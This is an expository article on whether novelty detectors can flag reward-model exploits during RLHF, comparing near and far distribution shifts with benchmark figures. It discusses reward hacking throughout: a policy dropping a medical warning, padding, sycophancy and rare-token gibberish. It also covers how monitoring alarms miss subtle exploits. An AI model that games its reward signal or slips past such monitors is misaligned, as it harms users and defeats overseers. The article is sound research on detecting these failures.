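# Near-distribution novelty detection and subtle reward exploits in language model outputs

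## Reward models, reward exploits and the case for a novelty alarm

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which made ChatGPT possible and is still a standard stage in building chat assistants. People compare answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the score is only a proxy for quality, a language model under enough optimization can find answers that score well without being good. One possible safeguard is novelty detection, the branch of machine learning that tries to recognize data unlike the data a system was trained on. If such answers look unfamiliar, a detector can raise an alarm.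 But detectors recognize large departures from familiar data much better than small ones, and many of these bad answers read like ordinary good ones.

### From preferences to a score

Training data for a reward model comes in pairs. A labeler reads a prompt $x$ and two answers and marks one as better. In the standard recipe, which Lambert (2026) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the whole answer into one number $r(x,y)$, and adjust the network to minimize

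$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the chance that a judge picks one item over another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 predicts a coin toss. A gap of 2 predicts that the labeler picks the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and the loss is then 0.13 if the labeler did and 2.13 if not.

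The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 3 means little by itself. The comparisons also constrain the network only on answers like the ones that labelers compared. Those answers usually come from the reference policy, which is the language model before optimization ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the outputs). Even on these answers, the labels are noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early OpenAI study, people picked the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

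### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model does not change, so every candidate is an answer it could have produced without the reward model.

Reinforcement learning does change the language model. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. With nothing to hold it back, this process tends to end in incoherent text. Ziegler and colleagues therefore had the policy maximize a penalized reward,

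$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_0$ the reference policy. The difference in parentheses is the logarithm of the density ratio, the number of times likelier an answer is under the optimized policy than under the reference policy. An answer that has become 148 times likelier costs $5\beta$, because the natural logarithm of 148 is about 5. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm of the ratio is the KL divergence between the two policies, measured in nats, and $\beta$ sets the price of each nat. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents RLHF with the same arrangement of policy, reward model and reference model.

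Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy from moving "too far from the range where r is valid". On this view, a reward model's scores are valid only for a certain range of outputs, and trouble starts when the policy leaves that range.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on part of those labels, then optimized against the proxies with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first, peaked, and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The same pattern appears in current training setups that replace the learned reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria for a grader to check. In a medical run in *Rubric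 Dropout* (2026), the gold measure of quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

### What counts as a reward exploit

A reward exploit is an answer that the reward model or grader scores highly even though it is not good by the standard the score is meant to measure. Suppose someone who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. A good answer is that a day or two is fine for most people, but that the combination can strain the kidneys, so anyone with kidney disease should ask a pharmacist first. Without the part about kidneys, the answer is still fluent and polite, but it could hurt someone. Suppose the reward model gives the full answer 1.1 and the shortened one 1.6, because labelers tended to pick brisk, confident replies. That gap means a predicted 62% of labelers would choose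 the shortened version. Best-of-n returns the shortened version whenever these two answers have the highest scores, and reinforcement learning makes similar answers more common across medical questions.

The shortened answer doesn't look odd, and the reference policy would have written it occasionally. Other exploits are bizarre. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (the word fragments from which language models build text) because a quirk of training gave those tokens high scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes a less extreme case study, in which a reward model had come to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Known exploits range from gibberish to prose that an expert would have to check.

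The definition leaves open whose standard counts. The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained became what they called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Labelers preferred these summaries even to human-written ones, perhaps because some labelers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The copying was a success by the labelers' verdict, but if the standard is a useful summary, some of it may have exploited the labelers themselves. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment captures only the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, not the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

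### How a novelty detector works

A novelty detector is a rule fitted only on familiar data. It scores how unfamiliar each new item is and flags the item if the score reaches a threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) use this form in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that compares about 40 detection methods on images. The threshold can also come from familiar data. A developer who accepts false alarms on 5% of ordinary items sets it at the score that 5% of held-out familiar items exceed.

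Five scores recur in the literature. The maximum softmax probability is the probability that a classifier assigns to its top class, and a low value suggests novelty. The energy score is $-\log \sum_i e^{f_i}$, where the $f_i$ are the classifier's raw class scores before they are converted into probabilities, and a higher value suggests novelty. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network's top probability was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, so this score barely distinguishes them. Their energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

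Mahalanobis distance works on internal representations instead of outputs. It measures how far an item's representation $s$ lies from the mean $\mu$ of the familiar data, with each direction scaled by how much that data varies along it:

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the familiar representations. A step of length 1 counts as 10 in a direction where familiar items have a standard deviation of 0.1, and as 0.2 where their standard deviation is 5. A nearest-neighbor score measures the distance to the closest familiar items, so it doesn't assume that familiar data forms a single cloud around a mean. For text, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under a language model, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. If that language model is the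 reference policy, high perplexity means the policy would have been unlikely to write the answer.

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar items that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of novel or exploited items that it flags. The most common summary, AUROC, needs no threshold: it is the probability that the detector ranks a random novel item above a random familiar one, so 50% is chance. AUROC can hide a good deal. Averaged over six sets of novel images, Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.9% for softmax probability and 91.9% for energy, close to a tie. At a false alarm rate of 5%, softmax probability caught 49% of the novel images and energy caught 67%. (Liu and colleagues count familiar items as the "positives" and OpenOOD counts novel ones, so the "false positive rate at 95%" in the two papers refers to different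 quantities.)

When exploits are rare, false alarms can also outnumber the exploits a detector catches. If 100 answers in 10,000 are exploits, a detector that catches 67% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary answers will flag 67 exploits and 495 ordinary answers.

### The hopeful proposal

Nobody can train a reward model that is right about every possible text, but developers hope a novelty alarm can make that unnecessary. They check the reward model on answers from the reference policy, fit a novelty detector on those same answers, and run the detector throughout optimization. They trust the reward model's score until the detector flags an answer. Then they either stop optimizing or collect human labels on the flagged answers and retrain the reward model on them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, supplies the rationale that reward hacking can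 be viewed as optimization querying the reward model in regions that preference data constrain poorly. If that is right, detecting those regions would solve most of the problem.

Correcting the reward model as the policy changes has a good record. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs on fresh comparisons 19 times during optimization. On summarizing Reddit posts, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the original data. On simpler style tasks, the fresh data made no difference. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) achieves something similar without new labels, by reweighting the old comparisons toward answers that the current policy is likely to write. Both methods correct on a schedule, whereas an alarm would show where expensive human labels are most needed.

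LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at such an alarm in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They put the reward model's scores for a pair of answers into the energy formula in place of class scores, which requires no access to the model's internals. Energy falls as reward rises, so raising an answer's score also makes its pair look more familiar, which is a drawback for catching exploits.

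Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use Mahalanobis distance instead. They compute it in a compressed representation trained to keep only the information that predicts preferences, and flag an answer if a reference answer would have less than a 1% chance of being that far from the rest. They use the share of flagged answers to monitor the whole training run, and a rise is a reason to stop early. More generally, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends that developers monitor for drift away from the reward model's training data.

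### The objection

The case against relying on a novelty alarm has four premises, and the third is meant to follow from the first two. Here, a near shift is new data that has the same style and surface features as the familiar data but differs in content or meaning. A far shift is new data that clearly differs in both style and content.

1. Novelty detectors are weak on near shifts.
2. Most reward exploits in text are near shifts.
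3. So a novelty alarm misses most reward exploits.
4. The exploits it misses do enough harm to matter.

The first premise comes from image recognition, where Zhang and colleagues sort their test data into near and far groups because the two often differ greatly in difficulty. The premise may or may not carry over to written answers.

The deleted kidney warning is the sort of case that defenders of the second premise have in mind. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that a policy can exploit an easily produced feature, such as a sycophantic tone, with hardly any effect on KL divergence. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that very small, well-targeted changes could alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget. The gibberish exploits are evidence against the premise, so whether it holds depends on how common each kind of exploit is in practice.

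A detector can be weak on individual answers and still informative about a training run, so the third premise does not follow automatically. Suppose a detector catches only 20% of exploits at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 300 of the 1,000 answers in a batch are exploits. It would flag about 95 answers, compared with about 50 in a batch of ordinary ones, and chance alone would almost never produce so large an excess. If only 10 of the 1,000 are exploits, the expected excess is one or two answers, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The third premise is therefore safest for rare exploits and for alarms that have to judge answers one at a time.

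The fourth premise answers the objection that a small departure from good answers can do only a small amount of damage. LeVine and colleagues provide some evidence against that objection. They corrupted answers by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random, then compared the reward model's accuracy at picking the better answer with its confidence. Under light corruption, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. Under heavy corruption, confidence fell too, and it matched accuracy better than it had on clean text. Random word edits are not exploits, and LeVine and colleagues do not present them as realistic. But if real exploits follow the same pattern, a reward model's confidence is least reliable for small departures, where a novelty alarm is also supposed to be weakest.

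Each of the four premises could fail on its own, and the sections that follow test them against the evidence.

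## What "near" and "far" mean for images and for written answers

The objection to novelty alarms combines evidence from photographs with a claim about single pieces of writing. Researchers classify the photographs as near or far one dataset at a time. If "near" means something different for single pieces of writing, the objection fails even if the evidence and the claim are both correct, so the word needs a definition first.

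### Style and content

Researchers who build image benchmarks distinguish two kinds of change. In a semantic shift, the subject is new, as when a classifier trained on photos of cats and dogs receives a photo of a giraffe. In a covariate shift, the subject is familiar but looks different, as in a charcoal drawing of a cat.

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues later extended, defines near data as having only a semantic shift and far data as also having an obvious covariate shift. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the near data is CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 other categories) and TinyImageNet. The far data includes handwritten digits, close-ups of textures and pictures of whole scenes. The benchmark leaves out 1,207 TinyImageNet pictures that show CIFAR-10 subjects, because those are not new to the classifier.

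Nearness in this sense is a relation between two datasets. FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, is far from CIFAR-10 but near MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a similarly plain background.

Style and content can each change or stay the same, and "near" and "far" name only two of the four combinations. Neither term covers a change of style with the same content. Zhang and colleagues count pictures that differ only in style as familiar, because a blurry dog is still a dog, although many detectors tend to flag them. The written equivalent is an honest answer in an unusual style.

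Other researchers leave style out of the definition. *Vision Also You Need*, a 2026 paper on detection with multimodal language models, defines near classes as closely related and often similar in appearance, such as dogs and wolves, and far classes as distant in meaning. By that definition, a charcoal drawing of a wolf could still be near to a photograph of a dog.

### A formal definition that most exploits fail

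Zhang and colleagues noticed that earlier work had no exact definition of "out-of-distribution", the field's term for novel data, and supplied one. Let $p_{\text{fam}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ be the probability densities of familiar and new data over pairs of an input and its label. The new data is out-of-distribution if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region $R$ such that

$$\int_R p_{\text{new}} > \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \int_R p_{\text{fam}} < \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } \varepsilon > 0$$

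In words, some region contains 99% of the new data, or 99.9%, and essentially no familiar data. Read literally, the condition requires the region to contain no familiar data at all, because zero is the only probability smaller than every positive $\varepsilon$. Pictures of cars meet this condition when the familiar data is a set of labeled animal pictures.

An exploit that the reference policy sometimes produces does not pass. Suppose the reference policy leaves out the kidney warning in one of every 1,000 answers, always in the same words, and the optimized policy gives that answer every time. Any region that holds most of the optimized policy's answers must include that answer, so it also holds at least 0.1% of the reference policy's answers. The same reasoning applies to everything best-of-n returns, because every candidate comes from the reference policy.

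Using labels doesn't make the definition work for written answers either. A photograph of a wolf may look much like one of a husky, but if no familiar picture is labeled "wolf", the pair of picture and label is new. For a written answer, the label is its quality, which doesn't depend on which policy wrote the text. A bad answer isn't a new kind of example for a reward model, because the model was trained on pairs in which one answer was worse than the other.

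A language model normally gives every token some positive probability, so unless the developer cuts off the rarest tokens, the reference policy could in principle write any string, and even gibberish fails the literal test. A usable definition has to fix $\varepsilon$ at some small value, such as one in a million. Gibberish then counts as novel, but an answer that leaves out the kidney warning does not. A detector that ignores the missing warning would be working as designed, even though the omission could harm someone with kidney disease.

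Papers disagree on whether near data may overlap with familiar data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) describes the near case as one with "similar and possibly even overlapping domains", and links the difficulty to the lack of a guaranteed gap between familiar and novel data. That description fits reward exploits better than the formal definition does. However, it means a perfect detector may not exist, because no rule can always tell which of two overlapping distributions an item came from.

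### Groups sorted by difficulty

In the extended benchmark, Zhang and colleagues still group the CIFAR data by content. The near pictures show specific objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far ones show digits, textures or scenery. The researchers also keep differences in style small by including near data from the same source. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of one older collection.

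The paper handles ImageNet-1K differently. ImageNet-1K is a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 categories, so varied that it's hard to say which other pictures are close in meaning. The paper therefore groups the candidate datasets by how well existing detectors did on each one. SSB-hard and NINCO, two sets of photographs from categories outside the 1,000, are in the near group. iNaturalist (pictures of wild species), Textures and OpenImage-O are in the far group. The paper uses "hard" and "easy" as synonyms for near and far.

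For ImageNet, the finding that detectors do worse on near data is partly true by definition, because the data was sorted into near and far by how well earlier detectors did on it. The result does show that the same data is difficult for many detectors, but it can't show that closeness in meaning causes the difficulty, because that wasn't how the groups were chosen.

For ImageNet, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O appear to have moved from near to far between versions. Yang, Wang and colleagues named only textures, handwritten digits and house numbers as far, which left those two datasets as near. Zhang and colleagues also criticize a rival benchmark for using a particular detector's scores to sort images into difficulty levels, since each detector then gets different test data. Their own groups avoid that problem because they are the same for every detector, but Zhang and colleagues still used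 scores to set them.

The grouping can be partly defended on the basis of content. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) calls SSB-hard near because its 980 categories come from the larger ImageNet collection and are close in meaning to the familiar 1,000. It also describes iNaturalist's species as very different from ImageNet-1K's object categories. Sorting by meaning might therefore have produced much the same groups. Still, the CIFAR comparisons are better evidence for the objection's first premise, because detector scores played no part in forming the CIFAR groups.

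Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, replace both methods with a measurement. They pass each dataset through CLIP, a network that represents pictures and captions in a shared space, and calculate its distance from the familiar data in four ways. A clustering algorithm then sorts the datasets into near, middle and far groups. House-number photographs are in the middle group for CIFAR but the far group for TinyImageNet, so the same pictures can be near or far depending on what is familiar. The order of the datasets was mostly the same across three versions of CLIP, but one of the four distances, which compares pictures with the names of the familiar classes, was unstable across versions. The method only partly removes the circularity, because a detector that measures distance in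 a space like CLIP's has an advantage on data that is far in CLIP's space.

Near objects can also be easier than far ones for one part of a task and harder for another. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that must locate objects in a picture as well as name them. For a system trained to recognize dogs, cats and horses, the near objects included foxes, bears and zebras. The systems located near objects more easily than far ones, but mistook them for known objects more often. They seldom made that mistake with far objects.

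### Adjacent data

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, describe a case they call adjacent, in which novel data is even closer to familiar data than in the near case. They take a single dataset, pick a random quarter of its classes as novel, and treat the rest as familiar, to make the features of the two groups overlap as much as possible. In a set of face photographs labeled with seven expressions, the same person can then appear smiling in a familiar picture and scowling in a novel one. They also do this with 196 types of car, which differ by make, model and year, and with 101 dishes.

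On the faces, detectors trained on the pictures without expression labels had AUROCs between 46% and 55%, which is about chance. The softmax probability of an ordinary classifier trained with those labels reached 71%. But splitting one dataset does not always produce this much overlap. On the CIFAR sets, split in the same way, a method without labels did reasonably well, probably because those classes look less alike.

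They also prove that after any finite random sample, there is still some chance of meeting a label that wasn't in it. Real data is worse than a random sample, because a collection of diseases assembled today can't include diseases that first appear next year.

The answer without its kidney warning resembles the scowling face. Almost everything in it also occurs in good answers, but the small part that changed is important. The analogy is imperfect because "anger" is a new label for a classifier trained only on the other expressions, whereas a reward model's training already covers low quality.

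### Background and semantic shift in text

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, make a similar division for text, and define it by the label $y$ that a model has to predict. They split the features of a text $x$ into background features $\phi_b$, which are independent of the label, and semantic features $\phi_s$, which are not:

$$p(\phi_b(x) \mid y) = p(\phi_b(x)), \qquad p(\phi_s(x) \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s(x))$$

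Inputs can shift in their background features or their semantic ones. If a model that judges whether film reviews are positive receives book reviews instead, this is a background shift, because "book" replaces "movie" but "beautifully" still signals praise. If an assistant for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers, the shift is semantic. Often both happen at once, and the researchers then classify the shift by the more prominent one.

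For a reward model, the division between semantic and background features depends on which label is meant. A confident tone is a semantic feature if the label is the labelers' choice, because it helps predict that choice, but it is a background feature if the label is whether the medical advice is sound, since tone may be unrelated to soundness. Many reward exploits depend on this difference between the labels. Arora and colleagues describe a related failure in classifiers that rely on features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. These classifiers stay confident when they are wrong.

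Two of their experiments come close to the exploits at issue. In one, crowdworkers had changed film reviews as little as possible while reversing the verdict. The researchers fitted a small language model to ordinary reviews and used its perplexity to separate the edited reviews from the originals. The AUROC was 53.5%, compared with 63.7% using a classifier's confidence. The ordinary reviews already included both favorable and unfavorable ones, so a reversed verdict was hardly novel, and the scores may be low partly because there was little to detect. Even a simple classifier trained on examples of the edited reviews reached only 77.5%.

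In the other experiment, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the test data had "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence. Perplexity scored an AUROC of 19.6%, far below chance, so it usually ranked the padded text as more familiar than normal text. Language models give high probability to repetition. A reader would notice the padding immediately but might well miss a careful edit to a review.

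### Four senses of near

These definitions mix together at least four ways in which a written answer can be near to familiar ones.

An answer can be near in surface form, meaning that it has roughly the same words, length and layout as familiar answers. The number of edits needed to turn a familiar answer into the new one is a rough measure of the distance between them. This sense of "near" is closest to the first OpenOOD definition, in which near data keeps the familiar style.

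A written answer can be near in a model's embedding space, meaning that the model's representation of it lies close to its representations of familiar answers. Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbor scores measure this. The result depends on the model. One that mostly represents topic will place an answer with a correct dose close to an answer with a fatal dose, while one trained to check dosages may separate them.

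An answer can be near in density ratio, meaning that optimization has not made it much more likely. The ratio compares two policies, so the same answer can be near after one training run and far after another. Density ratio also differs from perplexity under the reference policy. A rare answer that optimization leaves equally rare has high perplexity but a density ratio of 1.

Finally, it can look like an ordinary good answer to a human reader, though this depends on the reader. A pharmacist may question a sentence that a patient accepts.

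### Five test answers

Take again the person on lisinopril with a sore back, and suppose a good answer reads: "A day or two of ibuprofen is fine for most people on lisinopril. The combination can strain the kidneys, so ask a pharmacist first if you have kidney disease. Acetaminophen is easier on the kidneys than ibuprofen." Here are five invented alternatives:

- The reversed fact swaps the two painkillers in the last sentence, so that ibuprofen becomes the gentler one. It contains exactly the same words as the good answer.
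- The stripped hedge drops "for most people" and the whole sentence about kidney strain.
- The padded answer keeps everything, then praises the question and repeats the advice over four more paragraphs.
- The odd but honest answer is a telegram: "IBUPROFEN OK MOST PEOPLE DAY OR TWO STOP CAN STRAIN KIDNEYS STOP KIDNEY DISEASE ASK PHARMACIST FIRST STOP ACETAMINOPHEN GENTLER STOP".
- The gibberish repeats a few rare tokens.

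All except the telegram are reward exploits if the reward model scores them highly. The table shows how near each one is to the familiar answers, assuming a network that responds mostly to topic, a reader without medical training, and a density ratio of 100 as the line between near and far. The percentages, also invented, are the share of answers of each kind before and after optimization.

| Answer | Surface form | Embedding space | Density ratio | Human reader |
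|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed fact | Near | Near | Near: 1% to 1%, ratio 1 | Near |
| Stripped hedge | Near | Near | Far: 0.1% to 30%, ratio 300 | Near |
| Padded answer | Far | Near | Near: 10% to 60%, ratio 6 | Near |
| Telegram | Far | Near | Near: 0.1% to 0.1%, ratio 1 | Far |
| Gibberish | Far | Far | Far: one in a billion to 1%, ratio 10 million | Far |

The four senses agree only on the reversed fact and the gibberish. The stripped hedge looks ordinary except that it has become 300 times as common. Best-of-n would need at least 300 candidates to produce that rise. The padded answer is much longer than usual, but the reference policy already padded one answer in ten, so optimization only had to make padding more frequent. The telegram looks stranger to a reader than any of the others except the gibberish, but it is the only one of the five that gives the patient good advice efficiently.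 An alarm that reacts to surface form would flag the telegram and miss the reversed fact.

After optimization, the four kinds of exploit make up 92% of the policy's answers. In surface form, only the reversed facts and stripped hedges are near, and they make up 34% of the exploits. In embedding space and to a human reader, 99% of the exploits are near. By density ratio, 66% are near with a threshold of 100, but only 1% with a threshold of 5, because the padded answers then count as far. These numbers are invented and don't measure how common each exploit is in practice, but they show that the same set of answers can be mostly near or mostly far. The claim that reward exploits are "mostly near" is therefore neither true nor false until someone chooses a sense of "near" and a threshold.

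The relevant sense of "near" depends on the alarm. For an alarm based on Mahalanobis distance, it is position in the embedding space of the alarm's network. For one based on density ratio, it is the change in probability between the two policies. Evidence that detectors are weak on near shifts has to use the same sense as the alarm. The CIFAR-100 results are about photographs that keep their style but change their subject, so they can't be combined directly with the observation that an exploited answer looks fine to a patient.

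## How much worse detectors do on near shifts

The objection's first premise is that novelty detectors are weak on near shifts. Researchers have tested this more thoroughly on photographs than on text. One large image benchmark supports it strongly, and two smaller ones support it only weakly. On text, the result depends heavily on the detector.

### The ImageNet results

The largest test is the ImageNet-1K part of OpenOOD v1.5. Zhang and colleagues took a classifier that recognizes 1,000 categories and collected 45,000 photographs from outside its training data that belonged to those categories. They compared these with about 55,000 near photographs and three far sets, using each detector to give every picture a novelty score. Earlier studies often tuned detectors' settings on the test pictures, which makes a detector look better than it would be in use. Zhang and colleagues tuned on separate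 pictures.

The table shows the AUROC of six detectors. Two of them, ReAct and ASH, edit the network's internal activations before computing an energy score. ReAct caps unusually large activations, and ASH removes most of the small ones.

| Detector | Near | Far | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 17.6 |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% | 16.3 |
| Softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 9.2 |
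| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 13.6 |
| Nearest neighbor | 71.1% | 90.2% | 19.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% | 18.8 |

All 26 methods with ImageNet-1K results did better on the far group than on the near group, by between 3 and 23 points. Some gap is unsurprising because Zhang and colleagues sorted these datasets by how well detectors did on them, but its size is still informative. A detector that ranks 96% of far pairs correctly ranks fewer than 80% of near pairs correctly.

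Miao and colleagues built their reward-hacking alarm on Mahalanobis distance, which was only slightly better than chance on near photographs. A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts an item's distance from the training data as a whole, reached 77.0% on near photographs and 86.4% on far ones. The weakness therefore depends partly on which version a developer picks.

### What the gap means for an alarm

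An alarm has to work at one threshold, and AUROC averages over all of them. To convert one into the other, suppose the scores of familiar and novel items follow two bell curves of equal width, with centers $d$ standard deviations apart. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{detection rate} = \Phi(d - 1.645)$$

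where the detection rate is for a false alarm rate of 5%. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because AUROC compares two random scores, and the difference between them varies more than either score does alone. The 1.645 is how many standard deviations above the familiar average the threshold must be for 5% of familiar items to exceed it.

ASH's AUROC of 78% on near shifts corresponds to $d = 1.10$ and a detection rate of 29%. Its AUROC of 96% on far shifts corresponds to $d = 2.43$ and a detection rate of 79%.

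In the earlier case, 100 of 10,000 answers are exploits. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the alarm wrongly flags 495 ordinary answers, however hard the exploits are to detect. If they are as hard to detect as the near photographs were for ASH, the alarm catches 29 of the 100, and a reviewer who reads every flagged answer finds one exploit per 18 answers. If they are as easy to detect as the far photographs, the alarm catches 79, and the reviewer finds one per seven. Flagging 5% of answers at random would catch about five exploits.

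Few developers would want to review 500 ordinary answers to find 29 bad ones. They could raise the threshold until only 1% of ordinary answers set off the alarm, which would cut the false alarms to 99. The alarm would then catch 54 of the far exploits but only 11 of the near ones. That is about five times as many far exploits as near ones, up from 2.7 times at the 5% threshold.

### Where the gap shrinks or reverses

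The two CIFAR benchmarks, which Zhang and colleagues grouped by content, are a fairer test of the premise, and they support it less.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, softmax probability had an AUROC of 88.0% on near pictures and 90.7% on far ones, while nearest neighbor had 90.6% and 93.0%. By the bell-curve conversion, the softmax figures correspond to catching 51 of 100 near items and 59 of 100 far ones, a much smaller difference than on ImageNet.

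With CIFAR-100, the order often reverses. Softmax probability did better on near pictures (80.3%) than on far ones (77.8%), and so did nine of the 20 methods that work on an already trained classifier, although for some the difference was less than a point. *RankOOD* (2026) lists results for individual test sets, which show how this happens. To catch 95% of the novel pictures, softmax probability had to flag 51% of familiar pictures when the novel ones came from TinyImageNet, a near set, and 62% when they were close-ups of textures, a far set. The classifier could be confident about a texture even though textures share almost nothing with the familiar photographs.

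One of the most extreme gaps on the same data came from a version of Mahalanobis distance that combines measurements from several layers of the network. It had to flag only 3% of familiar pictures to catch 95% of handwritten digits, but 96% of them to catch 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, so flagging at random would have done as well on CIFAR-10. A developer who tested this detector only on digits would think it was nearly perfect.

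Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on novel pictures as well as familiar ones, had the best near result on CIFAR-100. It reached 88.3% on near data and 81.4% on far data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near result to the novel training pictures, which resembled TinyImageNet. A developer could similarly train a detector on known exploits as well as familiar data, but the image results suggest this would help mostly with exploits like those already found.

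### When harmless changes count as familiar

In the standard tests, the familiar pictures all look like the training pictures, so a detector that would wrongly flag a drawing of a dog doesn't score worse for it. Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder version, which they call full-spectrum detection. They added three kinds of pictures to the familiar set: photographs with blur, noise and similar damage, pictures in other styles, and photographs collected later for the same categories. A good detector should flag none of these but still flag pictures from new categories.

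The near AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points on ImageNet-1K. Softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, which by the bell-curve conversion means catching about 10 novel items in 100 instead of 26. MOS, which organizes the categories into a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training on artificially varied pictures helped, but the best combination reached only 69.7%.

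The standard figures are therefore optimistic for an alarm on written answers, because honest answers also vary in style. The telegram about ibuprofen is an extreme case. More commonly, optimization makes a policy's answers longer, warmer or more heavily formatted, and many of those answers are still good. If such changes set off the alarm, the developer has to either review many harmless answers or raise the threshold and miss more exploits. Refitting the detector on the policy's new answers would stop the false alarms, but it would also make any exploits among those answers count as familiar.

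Zhang and colleagues count flags on altered pictures as mistakes, but their own figures suggest that these flags are partly justified. Including the altered pictures lowered the classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 54.4%, so it was often wrong about them. Similarly, a reward model may score the telegram badly even though its advice is sound. A flag on the telegram is a false alarm if the goal is to find exploits, but it may be correct if the goal is to find answers with unreliable scores.

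### Whether the gap is closing

Zhang and colleagues found that methods that did better on far data tended to do better on near data too, but that near results improved more slowly. They suggest this is because researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far data. If that is the main reason, designing and testing more methods on near data should narrow the gap.

The gap between near and far results on ImageNet-1K had narrowed little by 2026. Zhang and colleagues got their best near result, 82.2%, by using ASH on a classifier trained with varied pictures, and the same combination reached 96.1% on far data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector called InterNeg, which reaches 82.2% on near data and 96.7% on far data.

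InterNeg is still an advance because it needs no training on the familiar pictures. It uses CLIP, which can compare a picture directly with a phrase. It chooses 2,000 dictionary words that fit the familiar pictures poorly, then measures whether a new picture matches those words better than it matches the names of the familiar categories. During use, it also turns pictures that look clearly novel into extra comparison points. Earlier detectors of this kind were much weaker on near data. The three in Xu and colleagues' comparison scored between 60.1% and 76.7%. Detectors built on vision-language models now do about as well on near data as the older kind, but not clearly better.

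The InterNeg results can also be used to check the bell-curve conversion. With one kind of error held at 5%, Xu and colleagues report that the detector's rate of the other kind was 65% on near data and 17% on far data. The conversion predicts 63% and 17% from the AUROC figures alone.

A classifier normally learns only which category is right, but *RankOOD* also teaches it a fixed order for the wrong ones. For an airplane, for example, the classifier learns which category should come second, third and so on. Novel pictures tend to break this order. On a 200-category subset of ImageNet, *RankOOD* reports 85.3% on near shifts and 92.1% on far ones, compared with 83.3% and 90.1% for softmax probability. Both figures are two points higher than softmax probability's, so the gap between near and far is still 6.8 points.

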